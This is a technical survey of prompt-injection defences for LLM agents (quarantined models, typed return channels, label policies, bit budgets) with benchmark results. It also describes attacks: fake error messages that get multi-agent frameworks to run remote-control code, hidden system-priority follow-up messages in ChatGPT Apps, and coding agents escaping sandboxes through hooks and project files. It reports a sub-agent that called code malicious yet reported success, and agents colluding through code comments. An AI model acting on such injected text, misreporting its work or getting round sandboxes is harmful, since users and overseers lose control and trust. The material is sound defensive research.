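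Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a safeguard that catches one dangerous command in seven is weak, even if real users do somewhat better. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention to a few large questions than to many small ones.

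Kolluri and colleagues try to reduce how often an agent must ask the user for approval. If an email contains ten tasks that each need approval, their agent can ask the user to endorse the email once, then treat its text as trusted and carry out all ten. On AgentDojo, the agent, which they built on FIDES, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. They also argue that the usual comparisons make label-based systems look worse than they are, because undefended agents are scored as if they may do anything without asking, while real products often ask for approval.

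Endorsement creates its own risk because it applies to everything in the text, including anything an attacker has added. Garby and colleagues' agent lets the privileged model endorse data when it writes its program. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs. Both were on a task where the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent also could not make legitimate payments described in a file.

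### Narrower agents

CaMeL is designed to secure an agent with many uses. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) instead recommend building agents that do less. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

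The principle also applies to the restricted model's output, which should not leak private data, for example inside a link, or manipulate what an agent does next. In the two-model pattern, the output must therefore meet a strict constraint, such as being a number, or the privileged model must handle it only by reference.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, five of which limit what can come back from untrusted data.

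| Pattern | What an attacker's text can still affect | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model chooses from preset actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does | Tasks that nobody has prepared an action for, or that require reading a result |
| Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of actions first | The contents and arguments of those actions | Tasks where one result determines the next action |
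| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document | Tasks that do not divide into a simple question about each document |
| Dual LLM: Willison's two models | Stored values that the plan uses | Tasks where the text has to supply new instructions |
| Code then execute: the plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Values in the program | Tasks whose steps the program cannot anticipate |

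The sixth pattern removes the user's own request before the model writes its reply, and mainly protects against hostile users.

The ten case studies in the paper are design exercises without measurements, but they show that the two-model pattern restricts some agents more than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect it to restrict an email and calendar assistant very little, since strangers' emails should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. They worry that a reply drafted by the quarantined model might contain hidden private data, or instructions aimed at the user's colleagues, and that the privileged model would send it without having read it.

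When an agent screens job applications, a separate model can read each CV and return only predefined details, such as years of experience. A dishonest candidate can still exaggerate their experience, but cannot lower anyone else's score.

A coding agent that needs to learn from documentation on the web loses much more usefulness. In the safest version, the quarantined model converts the documentation into a strictly formatted list of a software library's functions, without the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting each function's name to 30 characters, and think an injection is unlikely to survive a strict enough format.

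Willison (2025), commenting on *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, was less sure, because 30 characters is enough for a name that suggests a destructive command. The controller can check a category against a list its developers wrote in advance, but it has no such list for the functions of an unfamiliar library. It therefore has to let through names an attacker may have chosen, and the privileged model will read them.

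## Return messages limited to numbers, choices and labels

An agent that fixes bugs in a public code repository often starts with a report from a stranger. Under Willison's two-model pattern, the privileged model would receive only an opaque reference to the report, so it would have no information about which of several thousand files to open. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 on 232 real bug reports. An ordinary agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs. An agent split in two, with nothing returned from the quarantined model, fixed none.

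CaMeL's programs can branch on a hidden answer, but only in ways the privileged model foresaw. Debugging consists largely of deciding what to do after each new finding, so for tasks like this the privileged model has to learn something from the untrusted text. Later researchers extended Willison's exception for fixed categories to other small types of answer and measured the drawbacks.

### Labels in FIDES

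In 2025, Costa and colleagues introduced FIDES, a Microsoft agent whose software labels every value for trust and secrecy. A value is either trusted or untrusted. The secrecy label can be public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the value.

The planner's conversation has labels too. If the planner reads one email from a stranger, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call the planner then requests. FIDES avoids this by hiding anything less trusted than the conversation behind an opaque reference, called a variable. It can hide individual fields, so the planner can see when an email arrived without seeing its subject or body. The planner can also reveal a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

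Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. One basic policy allows an action with consequences only if trusted data determined the tool and its arguments. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who have permission to read it. A policy can also set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in the body. Under that policy, FIDES would block the agent from sending the budget to an address from the shared meeting notes. The agent could still send Bob a summary of the notes if the user supplied his address.

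The secrecy labels follow data the agent copies into a tool call, but they do not cover what someone could infer from the agent's choice of calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an agent that asks the quarantined model a question and then sends 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both digits come from the plan, so neither inherits a label, but the recipient still learns the answer. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks. Preventing them would require blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

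### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose a user asks FIDES to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Costa and colleagues describe how the agent can do this while learning very little from the emails:

1. The planner requests the emails, and the software hides their contents in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and requires a yes or no.
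3. The planner reveals the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model for the details of the event, which stay hidden.
5. The planner passes the hidden details to the calendar tool.

Constrained decoding ensures that the answer in step 2 is a yes or no. Before the model produces each token, the software that runs it rules out all tokens that would break the required format and chooses from the rest. A hostile email may influence whether the answer is yes or no, but it cannot add any other text.

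A hostile email cannot skip constrained decoding, because it controls only what the model reads, not the software that restricts the output. This differs from a browser, where hostile code can skip checks that run inside the sandbox.

Costa and colleagues add the type of each answer to its label. They order the types by how much information a value can carry. A yes or no carries less than a choice from three options, and text has no upper limit. A policy can then make an exception for small types. If it accepts untrusted answers of one bit, the amount of information in a single yes or no, it treats questions about an email as follows:

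| Question | Possible answers | May the planner act on the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the email request a meeting? | Yes or no | Yes |
| Should the agent schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email? | Three choices | Only if the policy also accepts short lists |
| What does the email ask for? | Any text | No |

The labels do not record how many answers the planner has received. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for combining labels, several yes-or-no answers together still have the yes-or-no type. Ten such answers therefore get the same label as one, even though they have 1,024 possible combinations.

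In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object instead that the exception, though defensible, is hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at a particular run cannot tell whether a small value that passed was a harmless answer or a leak. In their own system, a program has to mark each exception explicitly.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never against FIDES with them on. An ordinary agent with the same labels and policies also resisted every attack, so hiding values was not necessary for security once the policies were in force. Hiding them mainly let the agent complete more tasks.

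| Share of tasks completed, without attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With policies on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. The advantage rose to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that was better at using the variables. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because the policies let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text brought little benefit and confused GPT-4o.

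AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection. Across all the agents, they excluded cases such as calls that a policy had blocked, messages that the policies allowed, and attacks that only altered some text. They also labelled data as untrusted wherever at least one AgentDojo attack could appear, using knowledge of attack locations that someone deploying a real agent would not have.

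These results do not test the exception for small types. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they evaluated because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. They classify only 20 of the 97 tasks as data dependent.

### Four permitted types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built agents that depend on small types. In their design, which came largely from the University of California, Berkeley, the quarantined model can show the privileged model four types of value:

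- whole numbers;
- decimal numbers;
- yes or no;
- a choice from a list that the developer has vetted.

One message can combine several numbers, choices or labels in a record or a list. The design limits lists to a short length, because a long series of small values could encode text. The quarantined model can also return opaque references. The privileged model can send information freely to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model cannot act on it.

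Jacob and colleagues tested the design on three agents. The first shops in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. An attacker can plant instructions in a product review, so the privileged model never reads the reviews. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent then computes the median of each score and counts the reviews.

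The second agent arranges meetings by email. The other person may use their replies to try to make the agent reveal private details from the user's calendar. The quarantined model reads the replies and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from preset one-hour slots. It can also store a description of the meeting, which the privileged model adds to the calendar without reading.

The bug-fixing agent has the most complicated message. The quarantined model reads the report, explores the code, and returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three repair sizes, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". A planning model that has not seen the report uses this message to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks one, but returns only the plan's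 number. The privileged model then repairs the code.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The small gains for shopping and scheduling, three more successes in 500 shopping requests and one more in 100 meetings, are probably due to chance. Each agent faced only one fixed attack text, so the lack of successful attacks mostly confirms that the agents work as designed.

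The protection covers only text that goes through the quarantined model. The shopping agent's privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, including the description, so the design depends on sellers being honest, even if reviewers are not. Similarly, the bug-fixing agent's design depends on the code repository containing no hostile instructions.

### Why bug fixing lost the most

Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop from 68.3% to 45.0% to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. Someone might report that a function raises an error when it finds nothing, but should return an empty list. The message can point to the function and classify the bug as "missing or incorrect return value", but it has no field for what the function should return. The privileged model has to infer that from the faulty code.

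Someone choosing between products mostly wants to know whether each reviewer liked the product, and a number can express that fairly well. A fixed list works even better for a meeting time, because the list contains every acceptable answer.

Choosing the fields for the bug-fixing agent also took considerable work. Jacob and colleagues tried different designs on 52 bug reports set aside for development, then tested the final one on 180 others. They suggest that future research could automate this step. Otherwise, a developer with a new kind of task would have to repeat it, much as browser developers have to design an interface for each new feature.

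### How much one review can convey

The two scores in the shopping agent's message each have 11 possible values, so a review can produce 11 × 11 = 121 different messages. Since each bit doubles the number of possibilities, the capacity of a message in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages. For 121 messages this is about 6.9 bits, slightly less than seven yes-or-no answers can carry.

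Taking the median reduces a single review's influence further. Suppose nine reviews have support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7. The median is the fifth score, 4. If the writer of the lowest-scoring review tricks the quarantined model into returning 10 instead of 2, the median rises only to 5.

The median support score is 4 if this review scores 4 or less, and 5 if it scores 5 or more. The attacker therefore has at most one bit of influence over the median, even though the review can produce 121 messages.

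This depends on the attacker controlling only one review. Ten extra reviews with a score of 10 would outnumber the nine honest ones and raise the median to 10. The agent would see that there were 19 reviews, but not that ten were fake.

### Whether a number can carry an instruction

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot contain an injected command, because a command requires some free text. This is convincing for a score from 0 to 10 but less so for whole numbers in general, since computers store all text as numbers and a number of unlimited size can encode a text of any length. The privileged model would have to decode the number and then obey the result, which seems unlikely unless something prompts it to. Still, limiting the value to a fixed range provides a much firmer guarantee than only requiring it to be a number.

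Lists need a limit for the same reason. The simulated calendar has seven days with nine one-hour slots each, so one suggested time carries about 6 bits. A list of three suggested times carries about 18 bits, and a list of unlimited length can carry any number of bits. Jacob and colleagues include a length limit in their general design, but in the calendar and bug-fixing agents they let the quarantined model choose the length.

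The bug-fixing message can carry much more than a review score. In a repository of 1,000 files with 1,000 lines each, identifying a region takes about 10 bits for the file, 20 for the two line numbers and 3 for the role. Ten regions would carry about 330 bits, enough for roughly 40 characters of ordinary text.

That does not mean an attacker could send the privileged model a 40-character command, because the model receives a list of places in the code, with nothing to indicate that it should be read as anything else. The number of bits limits how many messages an attacker can choose from, but we can't predict from it how a model will respond to any of them.

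A choice from a list is only as safe as the items on the list. The bug-fixing agent's software replaces each file number with the file's path before passing it to the privileged model. If strangers could add files to the repository, their file names could become part of the text that the model receives. Willison had a similar concern about function names from an unfamiliar library.

### Correctly typed but false answers

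Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent deception. An attacker could get the quarantined model to return irrelevant information in the right format, for example by pointing the bug-fixing agent to the wrong files. They regard this as distinct from prompt injection and do not try to stop it.

If an agent pays an invoice whenever the quarantined model answers yes to "Is this invoice correct?", one false yes is enough to lose the user's money. The Iago attacks similarly used replies that had the right type but that the receiving program was wrong to rely on.

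The damage a false answer can do depends on the actions it can trigger. A false meeting time may waste an hour, and the user can cancel the meeting. The developer has to consider the worst result of each possible answer, as well as whether the answer could contain an instruction.

### Schemas that include free text

Many agents already exchange structured messages for reasons unrelated to security. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has let tools declare a schema for their output since its June 2025 version. If a tool declares one, the server must return structured results that fit it. The protocol recommends but does not require that clients check the results. It also recommends that servers send the same data as text for older clients.

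These rules make results easier for software to use. But a schema can include text fields, and a result that matches the schema can still contain an injection in one of them.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) measured the effect in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The researchers started with attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent, then put the emails into a structured format with fields for the sender, the subject and a free-text summary. With this format, 6 of 149 attacks (4.0%) worked when the agent had to summarise two emails, and 30 of 211 (14.2%) worked when it had to summarise ten. When the researchers instead divided the tools between two agents, without the structured format, one attack in each group succeeded. Using both measures together stopped all the attacks.

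The structured format clearly helped, probably because summarising removed much of the persuasive wording. But the summary field could still contain text from an attacker, and the schema could not exclude it.

### Designs that make no exception for small answers

Girrens and Wang's agent, SPA, also requires the quarantined model's output to fit a schema. Every answer, however short, keeps the label of the text it came from and is never passed to the planner. The planner writes one complete plan for each request and receives no results, error messages or policy decisions that it could use to revise the plan.

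A plan in SPA can branch on a yes-or-no answer, but every step in the branch inherits the answer's untrusted label. If the calendar tool requires trusted input, SPA would block a step that creates an event only if an email requests a meeting. FIDES could allow that step under the one-bit exception.

This strictness accounts for most of the drop in completed tasks that Girrens and Wang found on AgentDojo. About 81% of plans ran with the label checks off. Turning the checks on reduced that to about 37%, and the checks rejected about 53%. They prevented very few attacks, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped all but 4 of 949. Those four all involved the same banking task. As in the CaMeL tests, the checks might have shown more benefit against attacks designed to alter data.

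SPA applies the same rule to stored results. A later planner sees a description of each result, written before the agent read any untrusted data, but not the result itself. In a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, later plans retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of the cases where one was available, compared with 95.4% without label checks.

Girrens and Wang also tried showing stored values to later planners, with the label checks turned off. The share of completed tasks rose from 62.5% to 65.9%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. They caution that the attacks in this test were not well suited to exploiting stored text.

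*CapLite* (2026), a design for small language models, restricts the values the agent can choose from. Before the agent reads any results, the planner fixes every action that changes something and leaves placeholders for missing values. Software then collects possible values from the results. For sensitive fields, such as recipients and amounts, it keeps only those that also appear in the user's request. Constrained decoding makes the model pick one of these values, answer "none", or ask the user. An attacker therefore cannot replace Bob's address with one the user never mentioned, but the agent also cannot take Bob's real address from the notes.

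### Limiting the total number of bits

*Trident* (2026) lets the planner receive information from untrusted text and counts it in bits. An administrator sets a bit budget before a task starts. Whenever the quarantined model returns a value that the planner can read, the software deducts that value's capacity from the budget. The capacity depends only on the number of possible answers, so a yes or no uses 1 bit and a choice from eight categories uses 3. The software deducts nothing for text, email addresses and web addresses, because they stay hidden from the planner.

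The software also deducts from a second budget when the planner learns whether an action succeeded. If an attacker's text can affect whether a tool call fails, the attacker can use the result to send information to the planner.

In the main example, a user asks the agent to handle a caterer's email about a staff event. The planner requests two answers: whether the email contains an invoice (1 bit) and which of three known suppliers sent it (about 1.6 bits). The planner does not see the invoice amount. The software takes the account number from the company's own supplier records, so the agent cannot pay a different account given in the email. An attacker could make the agent choose the wrong supplier, but only from those three.

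For a fixed user request and fixed random choices by the models, an attacker can cause at most 2ᵇ different sequences of actions, where *b* is the sum of the two budgets in bits. The researchers proved this and checked the proof by computer.

In practice, the limit is very loose. The median run on *Trident*'s own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for successes and failures, depending on the model. Even 24 bits would allow nearly 17 million sequences. *Trident* acknowledges that a single bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits that action.

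The researchers set the budgets so high in their main tests that no run reached them, so the results reflect the other protections. Their benchmark has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them untrusted text has to determine part of the plan. With GPT-4.1, they found:

| | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, without asking the user | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Trident, if the user approves every request | 60.7% | 4.1% |

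Of the attacks, 68.1% succeeded against an undefended agent. None succeeded against Trident if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Attacks designed against Trident succeeded up to 10.0% of the time if the user approved everything. Real users would fall somewhere in between. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that many users would often fail to reject the attacker's requests.

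Asking the user also helped FIDES a great deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 75.2% of tasks under attack when it could ask for approval, compared with 64.4% for Trident. But in 90% of those runs its planner read free text from untrusted sources, after which the user's review was the only check left.

### Short hints in plain text

Some of the Berkeley researchers later tried allowing a little free text. In Twin Agent, one model reads the bug report and follows the work of a second model, which can edit the code but cannot see the report. At each step, the first model can send the second a hint of up to 100 characters. The hint only has to cover what the second model needs next, so the first model does not have to summarise the whole report.

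Hu and colleagues found that this agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about the same as the undefended agent's 61.2%. The type-directed agent had fixed 45.0%, compared with 68.3% for its undefended version. The two tests used the same model but different sets of bug reports, so their figures are not directly comparable. They still suggest that a series of short sentences can carry most of the information that the typed message lost.

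Those sentences let an attacker send much more information. If each character can be any of the 95 on a standard English keyboard, a 100-character hint can carry about 657 bits, compared with 6.9 bits for a product review. Hu and colleagues rely on the assumption that strong models are hard to manipulate with very short texts. They also use another model to screen each hint for signs of an attack and tell the editing model to treat hints only as background information.

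The standard attacks all failed. A stronger attack had two parts, one to take over the model that reads the report and another to find hints that might persuade the editing model. The first part worked every time, but the complete attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. Longer hints generally let the agent fix more bugs, but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

When Hu and colleagues repeated the 11 successful cases five times each, none succeeded again. They conclude that the successes were largely due to chance and suggest running the agent several times and comparing the results. Without this safeguard, an attacker who can submit many bug reports needs only one of them to work.

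## Attacks through the channels of working agents, 2025 and 2026

Twin Agent lets the model that reads a bug report pass on only short, screened hints. Popular agent frameworks of 2025 had no such limit. In them, one agent read web pages or files and described them in ordinary prose to another, which decided what to do from the description.

### Error reports from sub-agents

In a multi-agent framework, a coordinating agent gives tasks to sub-agents that specialise in browsing, reading files or running code. The sub-agents return results and status information, such as error messages, which the coordinator uses to choose the next step. For example, if one way of opening a file fails, the coordinator can try another.

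Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, turned this ability to recover from errors against the user. They prepared web pages and files whose contents looked like an error message. The sub-agent that opened one reported the error, and when the coordinator tried to get round it, another sub-agent ended up running the attacker's program. The attack only required the first sub-agent to do its job of reporting what it found, not to obey the hostile text.

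Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024. AutoGen can coordinate agents in several ways, so there were five arrangements. For each pairing of arrangement and model, they used three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's harmless request, and ran every combination ten times. The attacker's program would have given a stranger remote control of the computer, so they modified the code-running agent to record the attempt and stop.

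When the user asked the agents to look at a hostile web page, the attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. (The figures for individual models imply higher averages, between 49% and 77%.) Three prompt injections from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time. Acting as the user, the researchers also asked the agents directly to run a program of this kind.

| Model | Ran the program when the user asked for it | Ran it after opening a hostile page, lowest and highest arrangement |
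|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58% to 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 43% to 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 14% to 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% | 2% to 60% |

The two OpenAI models usually refused the direct request, but often ran the program when running it seemed to be a step towards reading a page. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection if the model doesn't recognise them as dangerous.

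Even when a sub-agent recognised the danger, it did not always alert the coordinator. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code, but reported success to the coordinator, which then told it to run the code. With a required field for safety concerns, the warning might have reached the coordinator.

The attack also worked without a coordinator choosing the next agent. One AutoGen arrangement, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order, was about as vulnerable as the others. The agents could all see part of each other's history, so hostile text that reached one could influence the rest.

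The frameworks did not check whether an error came from the software that opened the file or from text inside the file. A file-reading tool can make this distinction because it can detect whether the operating system refused it access. It could report the result as a choice from a fixed list, separately from the file's contents. OpenSSH's monitor similarly determined for itself whether a login had succeeded. This would prevent a false error in the file from passing as a real one, though a coordinator that also read the contents could still be misled in other ways.

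Triedman and colleagues tested the frameworks in a laboratory and did not attack any live service. They say that whoever deploys such agents with access to people's data and command lines is responsible for users' safety. They consider the agents unsafe for work with untrusted content until someone develops a proper policy for handling it.

These rates would probably be lower today. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, even without CaMeL. But a 2026 study of ChatGPT found that a version of the same model followed instructions planted through one channel.

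### Follow-up messages in ChatGPT Apps

In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps, which lets other companies' apps run inside ChatGPT. A user might connect a flight app and a calendar app, find a flight, and ask ChatGPT to add the departure to the calendar. The model reads output from both apps in a single conversation and can call the tools of both, whereas each app can call only its own.

In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) examined the functions that apps can use. One of them lets an app post a follow-up message in the conversation, and the model responds to it. A language-learning app uses this to have the model write a review sentence after a vocabulary quiz, and a code-review app uses it to have the model plainly summarize the problems the app has found.

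The number of apps in OpenAI's directory grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 in early May 2026. Wang and colleagues surveyed all 888 and found that 75 (8.4%) used the follow-up function. The samples they checked by hand were harmless. Some apps build the follow-up message while running, often from text on the developer's server. OpenAI reviews apps before listing them, but a reviewer cannot know what such an app will send later.

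OpenAI's documentation lists two fields for a follow-up message, its text and whether the page should scroll down to it. The function's code silently accepted others. One raised the message to system priority, which OpenAI normally reserves for its own instructions and trains its models to follow over anything the user says. Another hid the message from the user, although the model still read it.

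Wang and colleagues found the extra fields in the code that ChatGPT sends to the user's browser. They confirmed from network traffic that the app's part of the page passed the fields to ChatGPT, and they used controlled comparisons to confirm that the model treated high-priority messages differently. They found no outside app using the fields, which probably exist for OpenAI's own apps.

The channel lacked a check of form, which would have rejected any undocumented field, and a check of authority, which would have let only OpenAI's own apps hide a message or set its priority. In Chromium, a Mojo message could have such a field only if the field appeared in the interface definition that security reviewers read.

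To test the danger, Wang and colleagues built two apps and ran them only in their own accounts. One was a hostile app for finding tourist attractions. The other was an honest hotel app with a single tool, which took a location. They tried two kinds of attack:

- The hostile app plants an instruction that has no effect until the user asks for a hotel. The model then searches in a different city from the one the user wanted.
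- The hostile app gets the model to call the hotel app immediately, without any request from the user.

Both attacks worked on all six models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Wang and colleagues ran several conversations for each but reported only whether the attack succeeded, not how often. GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording because it treated the app's messages as the user's.

The attacks needed only the documented text field. Removing the extra fields would stop an app from sending hidden, high-priority messages, but not from influencing how the model used other apps. The model is a confused deputy here because it can call the hotel app's tool, which the hostile app cannot do itself. The hotel app receives an ordinary search request and cannot tell that the city is wrong. A user who noticed would probably blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT made a mistake.

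Wang and colleagues also tried other ways for an app to influence GPT-5.5 Thinking.

| Channel | Purpose | Did planted text affect the model later? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | To have the model comment on an app's results | Yes |
| Suggested reply | To offer the user a quotation to respond to | Yes, if the user sent it, though the user might not see all of its text |
| Tool description | To explain to the model what a tool does | Yes |
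| Structured tool result | To return data the model asked for | No, the model read it but resisted every version |
| Text result from a tool with its own display | To return a written answer | No, ChatGPT removed the text first |
| Saved app state | To remember an app's settings | No, it never reached the model |

The same model ignored planted instructions in a structured tool result but obeyed them in a follow-up message. Most tests of prompt injection put the attack in tool results or documents, so a good score on one may be weak evidence that a platform's other channels are safe.

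Wang and colleagues reported the follow-up function and its extra fields to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty, which treated prompt injection as model behavior rather than a platform flaw. That classification may be reasonable for the planted instructions, but it fits the extra fields poorly, because ordinary software accepted them and OpenAI could remove them without retraining a model. When Wang and colleagues last checked, in May 2026, every connected app could still use the fields.

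They recommend removing the fields, showing every follow-up message with the name of the app that sent it, and asking the user before one app's message leads to a call to another. They argue that only separating the apps' conversations would address the underlying problem, and that even this would not solve it completely.

### Free-text summaries in ORBIT

ORBIT is a set of tools for testing attacks and defences in systems with several agents. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares four defences using these tools, including one called "dual-LLM". In this defence, a quarantined model without tools summarises everything a tool call returns, and the privileged model reads the summary instead of the original.

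This breaks Willison's main rule, under which the privileged model would get only an opaque reference to the summary. The exception for fixed categories doesn't apply, because software cannot check a summary against a list of categories.

In Bob's case, a summary of the edited meeting notes might contain the wrong address, as it could in Willison's design. But it might also contain new instructions, which the privileged model would read.

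ORBIT relies on instructions to the quarantined model to prevent this. The model must ignore any commands in the material, describe them neutrally instead of repeating them, copy only plain facts such as file names and numbers, and add a warning if something looks suspicious. But an attacker may have taken over the model that has to follow these instructions. Chromium's engineers likewise do not count the policy check inside a sandboxed process as a security measure.

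A summary may still make an attack harder, because the planted text has to influence two models in a row and survive rewriting. OpenClaw's structured format, which included a free-text summary, stopped most attacks but not all. The stronger attack on Twin Agent always took over the model that read the bug report, so it is realistic to assume the quarantined side will fail.

Hagag and colleagues tested their defence against three threats: users who ask for something harmful, agents whose instructions come from an attacker, and pairs of agents that secretly work together.

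| Threat | Model | Attack success without and with summaries | Ordinary tasks completed without and with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to a browsing agent | Qwen3-235B | 36% and 9% | 94.2% and 88.5% |
| Harmful requests to a browsing agent | GPT-5.4 | 3% and 0% | 90.5% and 80.8% |
| Requests to write malware | GPT-4o | 11.2% and 8.8% | 48.0% and 42.0% |
| One hostile coding agent in a team | GPT-5.4 | 72% and 48% | 55.5% and 46.5% |
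| Two coding agents working together secretly | GPT-5.4 | 30% and 24% | 55.5% and 46.5% |

ORBIT's software can test prompt injection, but this comparison did not include it, so the results don't show how often hostile text gets through a summary. Hagag and colleagues also used attacks that did not adapt to the defences, which they acknowledge probably makes the defences look better than they are.

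The clearest improvement was with Qwen3-235B, where the share of runs in which no agent took any step towards the harmful goal rose from 14% to 82%. This is a little surprising, because the harmful request came from the user and the defence only rewrites tool outputs. Perhaps the warnings in some summaries made the privileged model more cautious. Three simpler defences, including a paragraph of security advice in the agent's instructions, worked about as well in this test.

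Summaries did not clearly reduce malware writing. Hagag and colleagues explain that summarising removes planted instructions but preserves the meaning of code, and here the task itself was harmful. Against the hostile coding agent, a separate model that judged each action reduced attack success from 72% to 12%, while summaries reduced it to 48%.

Summaries were the only one of the four defences that measurably reduced performance on ordinary coding tasks. The loss, about 9 percentage points, is statistically solid. A programmer given a description of a file instead of the file would have similar trouble. The coding agents still completed nearly half of their tasks, whereas Twin Agent fixed no bugs without a return channel. Free text lets the agents do their work, but it also weakens the quarantine.

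The secretly cooperating agents communicated partly through notes in project files, such as code comments. Hagag and colleagues suspect that summarising sometimes removed these notes before the partner agent could read them, but the drop from 30% to 24% could easily be due to chance.

### Files that trusted programs act on

An agent can use files to influence ordinary programs as well as other agents. Coding agents often run in a sandbox that lets them change anything in the user's project folder but protects the rest of the computer. Programs outside the sandbox also use that folder. A code editor may look there for the project's copy of Python, scan the project's history with Git (a system for tracking changes to code), or load a list of tasks to run. If one of these programs runs something the agent wrote, the agent has acted outside its sandbox without breaking out of it.

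In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported seven flaws in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring agents on developers' computers. Four of the flaws, listed first in the table, involved files that a trusted program later acted on.

| Product | Purpose of the channel | What nobody checked | Kind of check | Response |
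|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Settings that run commands when the agent finishes a turn | Whether the user had approved the commands | Authority | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | An extension that looks for the project's copy of Python | Whether the agent had replaced it | Authority | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | An extension that scans the project with Git | Whether files under an unusual name were Git settings | Meaning | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
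| Antigravity | A list of tasks that the editor can run | Whether the agent had written the tasks | Authority | Google lowered its rating |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker, a service that runs programs in containers | Whether a sandboxed agent should be able to use it | Authority | Fixed |
| Codex | A list of commands that need no approval | What a command's options would make it do | Meaning | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
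| Antigravity | Features of macOS that the sandbox allowed by default | Whether they could start a program outside the sandbox | Authority | Google lowered its rating |

*The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) describes the flaw in Cursor's settings. Cursor can read a settings file designed for another coding agent, Claude Code. The file can list hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the end of the agent's turn. Programming teams use hooks to automate routine work.

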